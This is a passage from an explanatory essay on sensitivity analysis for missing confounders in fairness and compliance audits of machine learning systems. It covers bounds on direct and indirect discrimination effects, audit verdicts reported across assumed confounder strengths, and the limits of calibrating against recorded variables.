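Similar methods exist for causal measures of fairness, which separate direct discrimination from effects that run through other variables. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) uses prison sentences as an example. Race might affect a sentence directly, or indirectly through a defendant's earlier convictions, and the records may omit factors such as housing or family background. The paper's method gives upper and lower limits for each kind of effect. In simulations where the researchers knew the true effects, the limits contained them as long as the researchers had assumed a strong enough missing factor. Estimates that ignored missing factors were wrong.

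*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) includes this kind of analysis in the audit's verdict. In one example, it reports a non-compliance ruling with results for a range of assumed strengths of the factor. Even at the greatest strength, the lower confidence limit was about 0.21, above the compliance threshold of 0.05. A reader who thinks the factor is stronger than the auditor assumed can look up the result for a greater strength.

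Auditors cannot determine from the data which strength is right. Byun and colleagues say that $\gamma$ "is an assumption, not something we can estimate from data". Comparisons with recorded variables such as diabetes make the assumption easier to discuss, but *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) points out that the verdict can depend on which variable the auditor picks. According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), such comparisons put no limit on the real missing factor unless researchers also assume that it resembles the recorded ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) describes them as most useful when researchers already know a lot about what drives treatment.

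That resemblance is doubtful for many of the variables that matter in audits. Designers often leave a fact off a form because it is hard to record or because they never thought of it, and neither reason implies its effect is weak. An auditor with a particular variable in mind can replace some of the guesswork with measurement. For example, asking a few hundred randomly chosen patients about their finances would give a rough idea of how strongly money affected who got the drug.
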